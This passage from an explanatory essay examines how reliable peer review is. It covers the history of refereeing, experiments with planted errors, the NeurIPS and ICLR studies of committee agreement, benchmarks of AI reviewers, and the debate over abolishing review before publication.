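# Is peer review essential to reliable research? What referees check and what use checks

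## What peer review is, and four kinds of claim it vouches for

In peer review, other specialists in the field examine a research paper, usually before a journal or conference publishes it. These specialists, called referees or reviewers, send their opinions to an editor or committee, who then accepts the paper, asks for changes or rejects it. Most scientists regard a result that has not been peer reviewed as provisional, and newspapers often say so when they report one.

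Other people also test a result when they repeat the work or build on it, but results that get one kind of check don't always get the other. The historian of science Melinda Baldwin points out in *Is the Peer Review Process for Scientific Papers Broken?* that neither James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA nor Albert Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity went through peer review. Biologists have relied on the double helix since 1953. Many refereed papers, meanwhile, are never used. Is an unrefereed result that thousands of people rely on less trustworthy than a refereed result that nobody has used? That depends partly on what referees can see when they read a paper, and partly on what kind of claim the paper makes.

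### The review of one paper

Suppose a small team has devised a new method for training neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, and sends a paper on its experiments to a journal. An editor reads the paper first and decides whether to send it to referees. Most rejections happen at this point, according to *A Defense of Peer Review* by Dan Elton, who has published in physics and medical AI. If the paper passes, the editor picks two or three people who know the subject, often researchers whose work the paper cites. They read it unpaid, and at most journals the authors do not learn the referees' names, though the referees usually know the authors'. Twentyman and Selby (1991) guessed in *The process of peer-review*, an editorial for the *British Journal of Cancer*, that scientists agree to do this mainly because it puts them "into the thick of things", where they see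 new work early.

Each referee then writes a report, which the biologists Hyman and Vale describe as a way to alert authors and editors to possible mistakes, flawed interpretation and unclear presentation. For the training paper, a referee might object that the authors tried the method on only one size of network, or that a graph does not support the sentence beneath it. The editor forwards the reports, and the authors run an extra experiment, soften a sentence or argue back. They return a revised version with an answer to each point, and often the same referees read it again. The editor then makes the decision, using the reports as advice. Elton puts the whole process at three months to a year.

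Procedures vary between journals. Editors at *PLOS One* ask referees to judge only whether the science is sound, leaving readers to judge its importance later. At *eLife*, the referees and the editor discuss the paper until they reach a joint verdict, so authors don't receive contradictory reports. Both examples come from Physics Today's *In referees we trust?* (2017).

Most AI researchers would send the training paper to a conference instead. Large yearly meetings such as NeurIPS and ICLR receive thousands of papers by a single deadline. The program chairs, who run the selection, divide the papers among area chairs, and software helps match each paper with three or more referees who know the topic. Many of these referees have submitted their own papers to the same meeting. Within a few weeks they write reports and give numerical scores. Officially neither side knows the other's names, but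 authors who have already posted their paper online have often revealed theirs. The authors get a week or two to reply, the referees discuss the paper and may change their scores, and the area chair recommends a decision to the program chairs. The process takes about four months, which leaves little time for the long revisions that a journal editor can demand. Authors whose paper is rejected usually rework it and submit it to the next conference.

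In either case, a referee reads a description of the method, tables, graphs, and perhaps a proof. Referees do not watch the experiment, and often they do not see the data or the program. Even when the authors supply these, few conferences or journals require a referee to run anything. A referee of the training paper can judge whether the comparison looks fair as described and whether the mathematics follows, but cannot see runs that the authors left out, a bug in the code, or whether the team spent a month adjusting its own method and an afternoon on the rival one.

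Timing limits referees too. In *The Multiple Routes to Credibility*, the political scientist Thomas Leeper (2015) complains that they comment on research that is already finished and unlikely to be repeated, so they drift towards remarks about the manuscript. Michael Eisen, a co-founder of the publisher of *PLOS One*, said acceptance means that "a few (1–4) people read it over and didn't see any major ..." (quoted in Physics Today). Experiments with deliberately planted errors have shown that referees miss a good deal even in the text itself.

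### How refereeing became normal

Henry Oldenburg, who started the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665, chose its contents almost alone. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, traces the popular story that he invented refereeing along with the scientific journal to a 1971 sociology paper that misread or misdated some of his letters. The Edinburgh Medical Society came closer to refereeing in 1731, when it told readers that it sent submissions to the members who knew the subject best, without telling authors who those members were. A century later the Cambridge polymath William Whewell proposed that two Fellows of the Royal Society write a signed report on each paper, for publication. Whewell and the other referee disagreed so badly over their first paper that they struggled to draft anything both would sign. The Society continued to use reports but soon made them confidential,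 to help it decide what to print.

Refereeing was meant to avoid embarrassment, and nobody expected a referee to certify that a finding was true. From 1752 until 1957, the *Transactions* carried a notice that made authors responsible for the certainty of their facts. Many important journals, including *Nature*, relied on their editors' judgement without losing standing. The French Academy of Sciences decided against referees for its new journal in 1835 because they would slow it down.

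Einstein encountered peer review late in his career and disliked it. In June 1936 he and his assistant Nathan Rosen sent the American journal *Physical Review* a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. The editor, John Tate, returned it in July with ten pages of criticism from an anonymous referee. Einstein withdrew the paper, protesting that he and Rosen "had not authorized you to show it to specialists before it is printed". His surprise was reasonable, because *Physical Review* had published his 1935 paper on quantum mechanics, written with Boris Podolsky and Rosen, without sending it to a referee.

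The referee was right, however. In *Einstein Versus the Physical Review*, the physicist and historian Daniel Kennefick (2005) used the journal's logbook and surviving letters to identify the referee as the cosmologist Howard Robertson, who had spent less than two weeks on the report. Einstein and Rosen had mistaken a quirk of their coordinates, like the undefined longitude of the North Pole, for a real physical breakdown. Einstein ignored the report and sent the paper to another journal, which accepted it with the error still in it. That autumn Robertson went over the argument in person with Einstein's next assistant, Leopold Infeld, and they found a mistake. By Infeld's account, Einstein had independently found one the night before. The conclusion changed completely in the proofs, and the printed paper thanks Robertson for "friendly assistance" (Blume 2006, *Expanding the record on Einstein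 and peer review*).

Robertson, the referee, found the error, and a conversation between colleagues led to its correction. He could find it from the manuscript alone because the paper was mathematical and the manuscript contained the whole argument. A referee can check much less of an experimental paper this way.

Refereeing became general only after about 1950. Government money multiplied the number of scientists and papers: *Physical Review* printed 2,310 pages in 1940 and 24,544 in 1969. Editors who had once judged everything themselves could not keep up. In *Three myths about scientific peer review*, the physicist Michael Nielsen adds that science had grown too specialized for any one editor, and that photocopiers, on sale from 1959, made it easy to send manuscripts out. These changes explain why editors wanted help, but not why scientists came to see unrefereed journals as suspect, which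 Baldwin attributes to politics. In the mid-1970s, members of the US Congress accused the National Science Foundation, which funds research, of wasting public money, and one of them demanded its referees' reports with the names attached. Scientists answered that judgement by fellow experts was indispensable to science. During the same years, the phrase "peer review" spread to journals from medicine and grant committees.

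Accounts differ on when *Nature* adopted peer review. Nielsen and Leeper both date its formal system to 1967. Baldwin, who wrote a history of the journal, found that it published some papers without peer review until 1973, which is the better date for when refereeing became the rule. The earlier date may reflect the arrival of John Maddox, who became editor in 1966 and organized a faster reviewing system but would still skip it to secure a good paper.

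### Reliability, replication and preprints

The reliability of a published claim is the chance that it is true, or that it holds when someone else tests it. Writers on peer review also use "reliability" to mean how much two referees agree, which is different because both referees can approve a paper whose claim is false.

Replication tests a claim again with new work, usually by other people. It goes further than rerunning the authors' program on their data, which Leeper calls reproducibility. Rerunning the training team's program would show whether it produced their tables. To replicate the result, another group would write the method from scratch, or try it on a different network, and see whether it still did what the authors said.

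A preprint is a paper that its authors put online before peer review, or without it. Physicists have long read one another's work as preprints. AI researchers commonly post a preprint at about the time they submit the paper, so other people may be using a method months before any referee has reported on it. Some preprints later pass review almost unchanged, and some authors never submit theirs to a journal or conference. A reader can therefore infer little about whether a paper is right from the fact that it is a preprint.

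### Four claims in one paper

The training paper shows why it is too simple to ask whether a whole paper is reliable. To train a neural network, a program adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, in many small steps that should each reduce the network's errors. To save time, the program calculates each step from a small random sample of the data, so the step's direction is only a noisy estimate of the best one. Sometimes the errors rise sharply and never come back down, which researchers call training collapse. Suppose the team claims that its new method works, that it needs 20% fewer steps than the standard method, that it saves those steps by reducing the noise, and that it never makes training collapse.

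A *working claim* is a claim that a particular device, program or method does a stated job. The claim that this method works is an example, and someone can test it by running the method and seeing whether they get a usable network.

The 20% saving is a *comparative claim*, a claim that one method does better than another under stated conditions. The standard method is the baseline, the existing method that researchers compare a new one against. If the baseline takes 10,000 steps to reduce errors to a certain level, the new method should take 8,000. But if the team set up the baseline carelessly, a competent user of the standard method might already finish in 8,000 steps and would gain nothing by switching.

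The remark about noise is an *explanatory claim*, a claim about why something happens or works. It can be false even if the method works and the 20% is real. For example, the new method might work because it takes larger steps, not because of the noise.

The claim that training never collapses is an *absence claim*, a claim that something does not happen or happens very rarely. Such claims need a surprising amount of evidence. If training collapsed in one run in twenty, a team that ran the method thirty times would still see no collapses about a fifth of the time.

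An editor or conference committee accepts or rejects all four kinds of claim together. The referees may have checked the comparison closely and the explanation only lightly, but readers can't tell unless the journal or conference publishes their reports.

The four claims may need different checks because mistakes in them would come to light in different ways. If the method does not work, the first people to try it will probably find out. But someone who trains only with the new method never learns how many steps the old one would have taken, and gets a good network whether or not the explanation about noise is correct. A sceptical referee might catch an unfair comparison or a gap in the explanation, which users have no reason to look for. If collapse is rare, it may show up only after thousands of runs, when the referees have finished and many users already depend on the method.

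## How many errors referees find, and how often they agree

Referees look for mistakes in papers and help an editor or committee choose which papers to publish. A referee can do one job well and the other badly, because a paper with a wrong formula may still deserve publication, and a paper in which the referee finds no mistakes may still rank below others. Researchers test the first ability by planting errors in manuscripts, and the second by having two sets of referees judge the same papers.

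### Planted errors

The simplest way to measure how many errors referees miss is to give them a paper containing a known number of errors. Schroter and colleagues did this in 2008 with reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. They took three published reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients get a treatment, removed anything that identified the authors, and added nine major errors to each report. They then asked 607 reviewers to examine the reports. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* (Del Mar and Hoffmann, 2015) describes the experiment.

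*Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.05 of the nine major errors and about one of the five minor ones. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. The team trained some of them, but this made no significant difference.

The three-in-nine figure probably understates referees' ability somewhat. Houghton notes that some recommended rejection before listing every error. This is reasonable, since Del Mar and Hoffmann tell referees who find a fatal flaw to report it and stop. Other referees may have known little about randomised trials. On the other hand, all the planted errors were visible in the manuscript, unlike a bug in the authors' code.

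Godlee and colleagues (1998) tested whether referees find more errors when they have to sign their reports or when they cannot see the authors' names. They sent 420 *BMJ* reviewers the same manuscript, which had eight deliberate weaknesses. The reviewers who replied commented on two of the eight on average, and neither signing reports nor hiding the authors' names helped them find more. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled the randomised trials of attempts to improve peer review at medical journals. It found that neither training referees nor hiding the authors' names improved the reports. Telling referees that others would learn their names improved the reports very slightly.

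A journal usually asks two or three referees, so one may catch errors that another misses. If each of three referees had a one-in-three chance of catching any given error, independently of the others, together they would catch 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of the errors. But referees tend to notice the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones, so the real figure for three referees is probably between a third and 70%.

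### Errors left in published AI papers

Counting the errors in published papers shows what has got past referees in practice, rather than in an experiment with planted errors. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) did this for AI research in *To Err Is Human*. They built a checker that uses GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to look for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in a proof, miscalculated tables and text that contradicts a figure. The model first lists possible mistakes in a paper. In a second pass, it removes those that look like false alarms and marks as "substantive" any that could change a result or mislead a typical reader.

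They ran the checker on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It flagged 4.66 mistakes per paper on average, and at least one in all but 19 papers. More than half were in the mathematics. Most were minor, but 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the journal's papers had at least one that the checker marked as substantive.

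The researchers checked all 316 flags in 60 papers by hand. They confirmed 263, or 83%, and judged 86 of those to be substantive. To estimate how many mistakes the checker missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that team members had written, and the checker caught 60% of them. If both rates held for the whole sample, about 3.9 of the 4.66 mistakes flagged per paper would be real, and the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes.

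That correction is rough, because the team picked the 60 papers from those already flagged for a substantive mistake, and the checker may be less accurate on other papers. People also disagree about what counts as substantive. The checker marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the human reviewers agreed on only 62.

The confirmed mistakes vary widely in importance. One paper gave 500 training steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. Another overstated the size of a dataset by a factor of 100. A third claimed to prove that a type of neural network for analysing graphs never gives two different graphs the same representation, but the human checker constructed two that it represents identically. In a fourth, one invalid step undid three of the four main theoretical results. Someone who used the method from either of the last two papers might never notice the mistake.

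The number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer files could explain part of the increase, since NeurIPS began requiring appendices in the main document during those years, but the number still rose when the team checked only the first ten pages.

These figures don't show how well the referees did. The team ran the checker only on papers that had passed review, not on the manuscripts as first submitted, so the count leaves out every mistake that referees caught and authors fixed. The checker also had no access to code or raw data, and it did not assess the quality of the experiments, which is a separate weakness of AI papers. Still, the invalid proofs show that several referees can approve a paper whose central mathematics is wrong, even with the whole argument in front of them.

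### Would another committee choose the same papers?

Choosing between papers involves taste as well as checking, so some disagreement is natural. Researchers usually measure agreement with a correlation, where 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. Across 45 studies, two referees' scores for the same manuscript correlated 0.34 on average, according to Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025) in *The present and future of peer review*. The correlation was no higher in the natural sciences than in the humanities.

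An editor or committee combines several opinions, however, so the decision may be more consistent than any one referee's. NeurIPS has tested this twice. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two committees review each one independently. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, and the committees did not know that a second copy of the paper existed. Authors answered each set of reviews separately. A paper was accepted if either committee chose it, unless it had a fatal flaw.

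| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' mean scores | 0.55 | 0.575 before discussion, 0.586 after |

The random figure comes from the acceptance rate. In 2021 each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If both had chosen papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 of them, or 35.1%. The committees disagreed less than that, but their decisions were closer to random than to complete agreement. The 23% slightly understates the disagreement, because the 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and these count as agreement. Among the 764 papers that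 received two decisions, the committees disagreed on 27%.

The 50.6% attracted the most attention, but it does not mean that half of the accepted papers were bad. Many lay near the line and could reasonably have gone either way, and committees had marked some of their own decisions as open to change. Disagreement fell from 23% to 16% when Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) counted a near miss in one committee and a narrow acceptance in the other as agreement, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. But not every dispute was about a borderline paper. On 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions, and each was unanimous. The committees agreed least about which papers were the best: one chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

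*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) splits each of the 2014 scores into three parts: a quality that all of a paper's referees saw, the individual referee's habit of scoring high or low, and the referee's own opinion of that paper. After the habit was removed, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that the paper's other referees did not share. This is unsurprising when the form asks for one number to cover rigour, novelty and importance.

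Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the referees' scores had no detectable relation to citations. Among 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. The two concluded that the 2014 referees were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure attention, so these results are little evidence of whether the papers were right.

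They warn that in all such experiments, agreement between committees doesn't show that they choose well. Two committees that both accepted the papers with the longest reference lists would agree perfectly and choose badly. Disagreement is more informative, because two committees that reach opposite decisions on a paper cannot both be right.

### ICLR from 2023 to 2027

ICLR publishes its referees' scores, so researchers can track agreement from year to year. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, analysed the scores referees gave before any discussion with the authors. Between the 2023 and 2027 conferences, the number of reviewed papers in their data grew from 4,833 to 40,458. Since ICLR had not sent papers to two committees, they estimated agreement by comparing how much scores varied for the same paper with how much they varied between papers.

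In their model, each referee perceives a paper's quality plus a random error. Let *v* be the variance (a measure of spread) of the errors divided by the variance of quality. The correlation between two referees' readings of the same paper is then 1/(1 + *v*). Their estimate of *v* rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027, so the implied correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.19.

These modelled figures describe a referee's opinion before it is converted to one of the few scores the form allows. The recorded scores correlated at 0.245 in 2023 and 0.156 in 2027, so the fall does not depend on the model. Neither set of figures is directly comparable with the 0.575 at NeurIPS, which is a correlation between the averages of several referees. Averages agree better than individual scores because personal opinions partly cancel out. In the ICLR model for 2027, the averages of two panels of three referees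 would correlate at 0.42.

A simulated conference based on the model accepted the top 32% of papers by average score, the share that ICLR accepted in 2024 and 2025. With the 2027 level of noise, a second run with new referees accepted 47% of the papers accepted in the first. The figure for 2023 was 56%, and random choice would give 32%. A simulated paper in the top tenth had a one-in-four chance of rejection in 2027, up from about one in eight in 2023. These results are estimates, because nobody has reviewed the real ICLR papers twice, and "top tenth" means only that many independent referees would have rated the paper highly.

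Through 2025, the scores for any one paper were no more scattered than before, which suggests that careless referees were not the cause. The scores of different papers had moved closer together. Fewer papers received a clear acceptance and more scored just above or below the threshold, so ordinary differences of opinion decided more cases. In 2027 ICLR also switched to a coarser scale of four scores and went from about four reviews per paper to about three. In the simulation, these two changes caused most of that year's decline in agreement.

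Referees agree more after discussion, but this may not mean that their judgements have improved. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors had replied and referees had talked. Arbuzov and his co-authors simulated referees who only moved their scores towards one another's and learned nothing new. Agreement still rose, and the selection of papers got slightly worse. They could not tell from the scores how much referees learn from authors' replies. The best evidence available, from NeurIPS, is discouraging because the two committees' average scores were barely closer after discussion than before.

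However, Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, fitted a similar model to ICLR's final, post-discussion scores for 2017 to 2025 and found no significant trend in noise. Huang's simulated committees also disagreed about as often as the real ones at NeurIPS in 2021, which is some reason to trust models of this kind. The fall in agreement is therefore well supported for first-round scores, but the evidence for its effect on the final list comes from simulation.

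### What a leaky filter can do

None of these experiments measures how often referees accept a paper whose claims are false, because nobody has a list of which claims are false. We can still calculate what a filter of a given quality would achieve.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of 100 submissions are sound, and that referees accept 60% of the sound papers and 30% of the unsound ones. They accept 30 sound papers and 15 unsound ones, so 67% of the accepted papers are sound. Of the 55 rejected papers, 20 (36%) are sound. Referees' decisions can therefore be informative even when many are mistaken. A reader who knows only that a paper was accepted should raise their estimate of the chance that it is sound from 50% to 67%.

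Acceptance is weaker evidence that a paper is sound in a field where most submissions are weak. This filter accepts sound papers twice as often as unsound ones, so it doubles the odds that a paper is sound. If 80% of submissions are sound, the odds rise from 4:1 to 8:1, and 89% of accepted papers are sound. If only 20% are sound, the same referees raise the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, and a third of accepted papers are sound.

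Resubmission weakens the filter further. If authors send every rejected paper, unchanged, to a second conference with the same acceptance rates, 84% of the sound papers and 51% of the unsound ones get in, and the sound share of published papers drops from 67% to 62%. After a third attempt it is 59%. The share would be higher if authors repaired their papers between attempts.

Referees who miss most planted errors can still sort papers, because they need to find only one fatal error to reject a paper. A referee who finds three of nine major errors has ample reason to reject it. But if a paper has a single major error, the same referee has only about a one-in-three chance of catching it. Refereeing should therefore work worst against a careful paper with one mistake and best against papers that are bad in many ways, which is consistent with what Cortes and Lawrence saw in the citations.

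### What review improves

Referees also change the papers they let through, and here the evidence is more favourable. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal, which Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) report in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*. All the manuscripts in the trial went to ordinary referees, and a random half also went to a statistician. Two raters then scored the first and last versions of 115 manuscripts on a 36-item scale from 36 to 180 points. The average at submission was 84.5.

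Manuscripts reviewed without a statistician improved by about 4.6 points between submission and the end of the process, and those reviewed with one improved by between 9.1 and 11.3. Adding a statistician improved scores by an estimated 5.5 points, with the largest gains in the items on statistical methods and clear reporting. Suggesting that referees use a checklist had no detectable effect. The raters knew which version of each paper was the later one, which may have inflated the general improvement, but they did not know which papers a statistician had seen, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable. Bruce and colleagues combined this trial with another from the same journal and again found a benefit. Two trials at one journal are limited evidence, and the scale measures how well authors report their research, not whether the findings are true.

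The same experiment offers a little evidence of sorting. The 16 papers the journal rejected after review had started out 15 points lower, on average, than those it accepted.

Hopewell, Witt and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, surveyed researchers who had published randomised trials in 18 leading medical journals about the changes they were asked to make. Of the 258 who replied, 27% said that an editor or referee had asked them to change or clarify the main statistical analysis, and nearly all had done so. Editors or referees had told 23% to modify their conclusions, almost always to make them more cautious. Not every request helped. Over a third of the respondents had to add new analyses, and most of their published papers did not disclose that these were unplanned, which makes a chance finding look like a predicted one. Only 29% of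 the researchers contacted took part, and all of them had been published, so they may view their referees more favourably than other authors would.

*Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles* (Carneiro et al., 2020) compared biology preprints with their later journal versions. The journal versions reported about five percentage points more of the items a careful reader would need. That gain is real but small, much smaller than we would expect if review greatly improved papers, and again it concerns what the papers disclose.

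Tougher review might do more. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break down the published correspondence between referees and authors for 8,000 papers in *Nature Communications*. Papers that received stronger criticism and required more revision collected more citations over the next three years, even after allowing for the size and experience of the author group and the number of review rounds. The most common comments in the first round were about presentation, much as Leeper complained, but the strongest were about the paper's central ideas, logic and novelty.

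The association does not show that hard refereeing makes papers better, because an ambitious claim may lead both to longer arguments with referees and to more citations. The study also covers only accepted papers, so it excludes those rejected after tough reviews. Even if demanding review does increase citations, its effect on reliability remains unknown, because a highly cited paper can still be wrong.

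### AI reviewers

Refereeing is slow partly because it uses scarce human attention, and software that reads a paper in minutes is an obvious supplement. Two benchmarks from November 2026 tested such software much as the *BMJ* tested its reviewers.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors were wrong mathematics, wrong numbers, misreported citations and general inconsistencies, ranging from subtle to blatant. The researchers then ran twelve AI reviewers on the copies. Some were ordinary language models with a prompt, and one was Skepthical, the team's own system, which runs code to check numbers, checks equations with algebra software, and retrieves cited papers. The team also ran every reviewer on clean copies, and counted a flag as a false alarm if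 a panel of other AI models and automatic checks judged it clearly wrong.

| AI reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Flags that were false | Errors found, machine learning | Flags that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |

The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Two small models trained specially for reviewing found almost nothing. Nearly every system did worst on citation errors in astrophysics. Only Skepthical, which had to open the cited papers, found close to half of them. Claude Code, an AI agent that could have downloaded the same papers, never did. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Among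 the stronger systems, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so an author would have to check each one by hand.

The second benchmark, in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), used harder material. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set of errors proved too easy, so the final set included deleted sentences, such as the explanation of how a paper's main measure was calculated. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. That is a practical reason to use several models, since running the same one three times found no additional errors.

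All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors reported every measure and every excluded participant, and no system flagged its absence. Such an omission can hide the most damaging faults in an experimental paper, such as running ten comparisons and reporting only one. Litvak did not measure false alarms and only spot-checked the planted errors and the scoring. The tests ran between March and June 2026, and developers have since upgraded several of the models.

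Comparing these scores with the *BMJ* reviewers' three in nine does not show that software finds more errors than people, because the papers and errors were different and no human referee took either test. The benchmarks do show that a good AI reviewer catches most errors that someone can locate in the text, at a cost of less than a dollar a paper for an ordinary model. They do not test judgements of novelty or of whether the experiments were adequate.

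Authors can also use a check that cheap. The economist Johan Fourie works out the consequences in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026), a mathematical model of a journal with too many submissions. In the running example, expert referees can read only one paper in four. The journal gives the rest to an AI tool that passes three-quarters of the good papers and a fifth of the weak ones. Readers see the same stamp of approval whether an expert or the tool passed the paper.

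If half of the papers the tool checks are good, 79% of those it passes are good. Now suppose that authors can run the same tool before they submit and, with a little effort, repair whatever it flags. In the model, a repair changes what the tool detects but not the paper's underlying quality. If repairs take little enough effort, every author makes them and the tool passes every paper, so the share of good papers among those it passes falls back to 50%.

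When repairs cost more, only some authors pay for them, and the stamp's value depends on the cost of a repair, no longer on the tool's accuracy in trials. An author gains from a repair only if the paper goes to the tool, which happens three times in four here. If a repair costs $30 and displaying the stamp is free, the stamp must be worth 30 ÷ 0.75, or $40. If it were worth more, every author with a flagged paper would pay for the repair, and if it were worth less, none would.

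Fourie finds no such problem with expert referees, but only because the model assumes they see a paper's true quality without error. Real referees miss most planted errors, and authors can learn to write in ways that please them. The assumption that repairs leave quality unchanged is also too strong for some mistakes. Replacing an invalid proof with a valid one makes a paper more reliable, which benefits readers even if the stamp becomes less informative.

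The argument is strongest for whatever the tool cannot check. The team with the new training method could run an AI reviewer, correct a formula and make the text agree with the tables. The tool would then pass the paper whether the team had spent a month or an afternoon adjusting the rival method.

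## The arguments for ending and for keeping review before publication

Editors wait for referees' reports before publishing a paper, even though referees often disagree with one another and miss most of the errors that researchers deliberately insert to test them. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what would happen if authors published first and other scientists reviewed the work afterwards.

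### The case for publishing first

The philosophers Heesen and Bright (2021) argue in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* that journals should abolish pre-publication peer review and move review to after papers are public. Authors would put a paper in a public archive when they thought it was ready, and post new versions in response to criticism. Journal editors would then choose from the archived papers, still with the help of referees, and publish their choices as collections. Referees would still influence which papers a journal endorses, but they could no longer prevent other scientists from reading a paper. In a 2022 summary for general readers, Bright and Heesen compare the result to the film site Rotten Tomatoes, since readers could sort papers by the scores of either certified experts or everyone.

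Heesen and Bright consider one publishing system better than another if scientists produce more knowledge in less time under it. They set fairness aside except where unfairness slows research, and they ask defenders of review to support any claimed benefit with evidence. They also assume that scientists work partly for credit. Acceptance by a journal gives short-run credit, which depends on how an editor and up to three referees predict the field will value the work. Citations, prizes and a place in textbooks give long-run credit, which reflects how the field later judged it.

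Heesen and Bright then list the gains from abolishing review before publication. Other scientists could build on a result during the months it now spends in review. Nobody would have to referee a paper they did not think worth reading. Some evidence suggests that women polish their papers more because they expect harsher referees. They could stop writing for a few gatekeepers. Scientists' careers would depend more on the long-run credit their work receives. Libraries would save money. One 2008 report put the cost of publishing and distributing a journal article at about £4,000, while the archive arXiv spends roughly $10 per paper. The savings are the least relevant gain, because Heesen and Bright concede that free-to-read journals could deliver most of them without abolishing anything.

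Heesen and Bright also argue that review does not sort papers by quality or catch fraud. Papers in prestigious journals are retracted more often than others, exaggerate effects more and are no sounder in method, and referees rarely agree. Even perfect sorting might not help much, because a scientist needs the papers that fit her project, and these may not be the best ones individually. Referees almost never catch fraud, and Heesen and Bright quote a criminologist's explanation that "reading a paper is neither a replication nor a lie-detecting device".

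Critics of review before publication are right about fraud but overstate how badly it sorts papers. The two NeurIPS committees agreed more often than chance would predict, and a filter that accepts sound papers twice as often as unsound ones is informative even if it makes many mistakes. The critics' better argument is that acceptance by some journal shows little, because authors can keep submitting a rejected paper to new ones.

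Heesen and Bright admit that evidence is lacking on two other functions of peer review. It gives journalists, officials and other outsiders some assurance that at least one fairly disinterested expert approved a paper. It may also help unknown authors get attention, when they could otherwise lose out to famous ones. Sociologists call the tendency of famous people to collect ever more credit the Matthew effect. Heesen and Bright reply that the assurance may only make people overconfident, and that referees may favour famous authors too, but they do not claim to have settled either question.

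They reach their conclusion by imagining a table with a column for each issue and a row for each system. A system scores 1 on an issue if the evidence clearly favours it, and 0 otherwise. They give every 1 to abolition, so it "weakly dominates", meaning that it does at least as well on every issue and better on some. They therefore don't have to decide how much each issue matters.

The table uses 0 both where the authors expect little change, as with fads in research, and where nobody knows the effect, as with assurance to outsiders. Suppose faster sharing is worth 5 units of knowledge a year and assurance to outsiders is worth anything from 0 to 20. The table would still show a 1 for abolition and a 0 for keeping review, but the right decision would depend entirely on the unknown value. Heesen and Bright acknowledge "considerable inductive uncertainty" and call for more experiments. Their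 argument is a good reason to try the change in some fields, but a weaker one to adopt it everywhere.

### Rowbottom's three objections

Rowbottom (2022) replied in the same journal with *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, also judging the two systems only by their effect on knowledge. The first objection is that Heesen and Bright ignore the time and effort needed to change systems. Universities and funders have built their procedures around journals, and scientists would have to spend research time building and learning a replacement. This one-time loss is unlikely to outweigh gains that recur every year. But it is an issue on which the present system does better, which is enough to defeat the claim of dominance, that ending review is at least as good on every issue. Someone then has to weigh the losses against the gains, which Heesen and Bright hoped to avoid.

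The second objection is that supporters of ending review before publication overlook ways in which it helps to avoid bias, such as hiding the author's name, which is hard to do once a paper is public. This matters more in philosophy, where most referees do not know whose work they are reading, than at most other journals, where referees already know the authors' names. Hiding names doesn't always work. Elton cites a 1985 study of one biomedical journal in which 34% of referees could still identify an author or the author's department. An archive could also withhold names for the first few months after a paper appears. The objection counts against the proposal as it stands, but its supporters could answer much of it.

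Third, Rowbottom argues that more papers would be published after the change, which would itself harm research. In the earlier invented example, half of the 100 submissions were sound. About 80 were published once authors had tried three journals, and 59% of those were sound. Publishing everything would add 20 papers, 17 of them unsound. If scientists read no more than before, the average paper would also get a fifth fewer readings. In fields where authors already post preprints, those 20 papers are public anyway. In other fields, this is the most serious of the three objections, because post-publication review depends on having enough readers.

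### Twenty-five readers or three referees

Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2022), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, go further than the earlier paper and argue that open review would sort papers better than journals do. They rely on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 about groups voting on a question with a right answer, such as whether a paper is good. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and members make their mistakes independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority.

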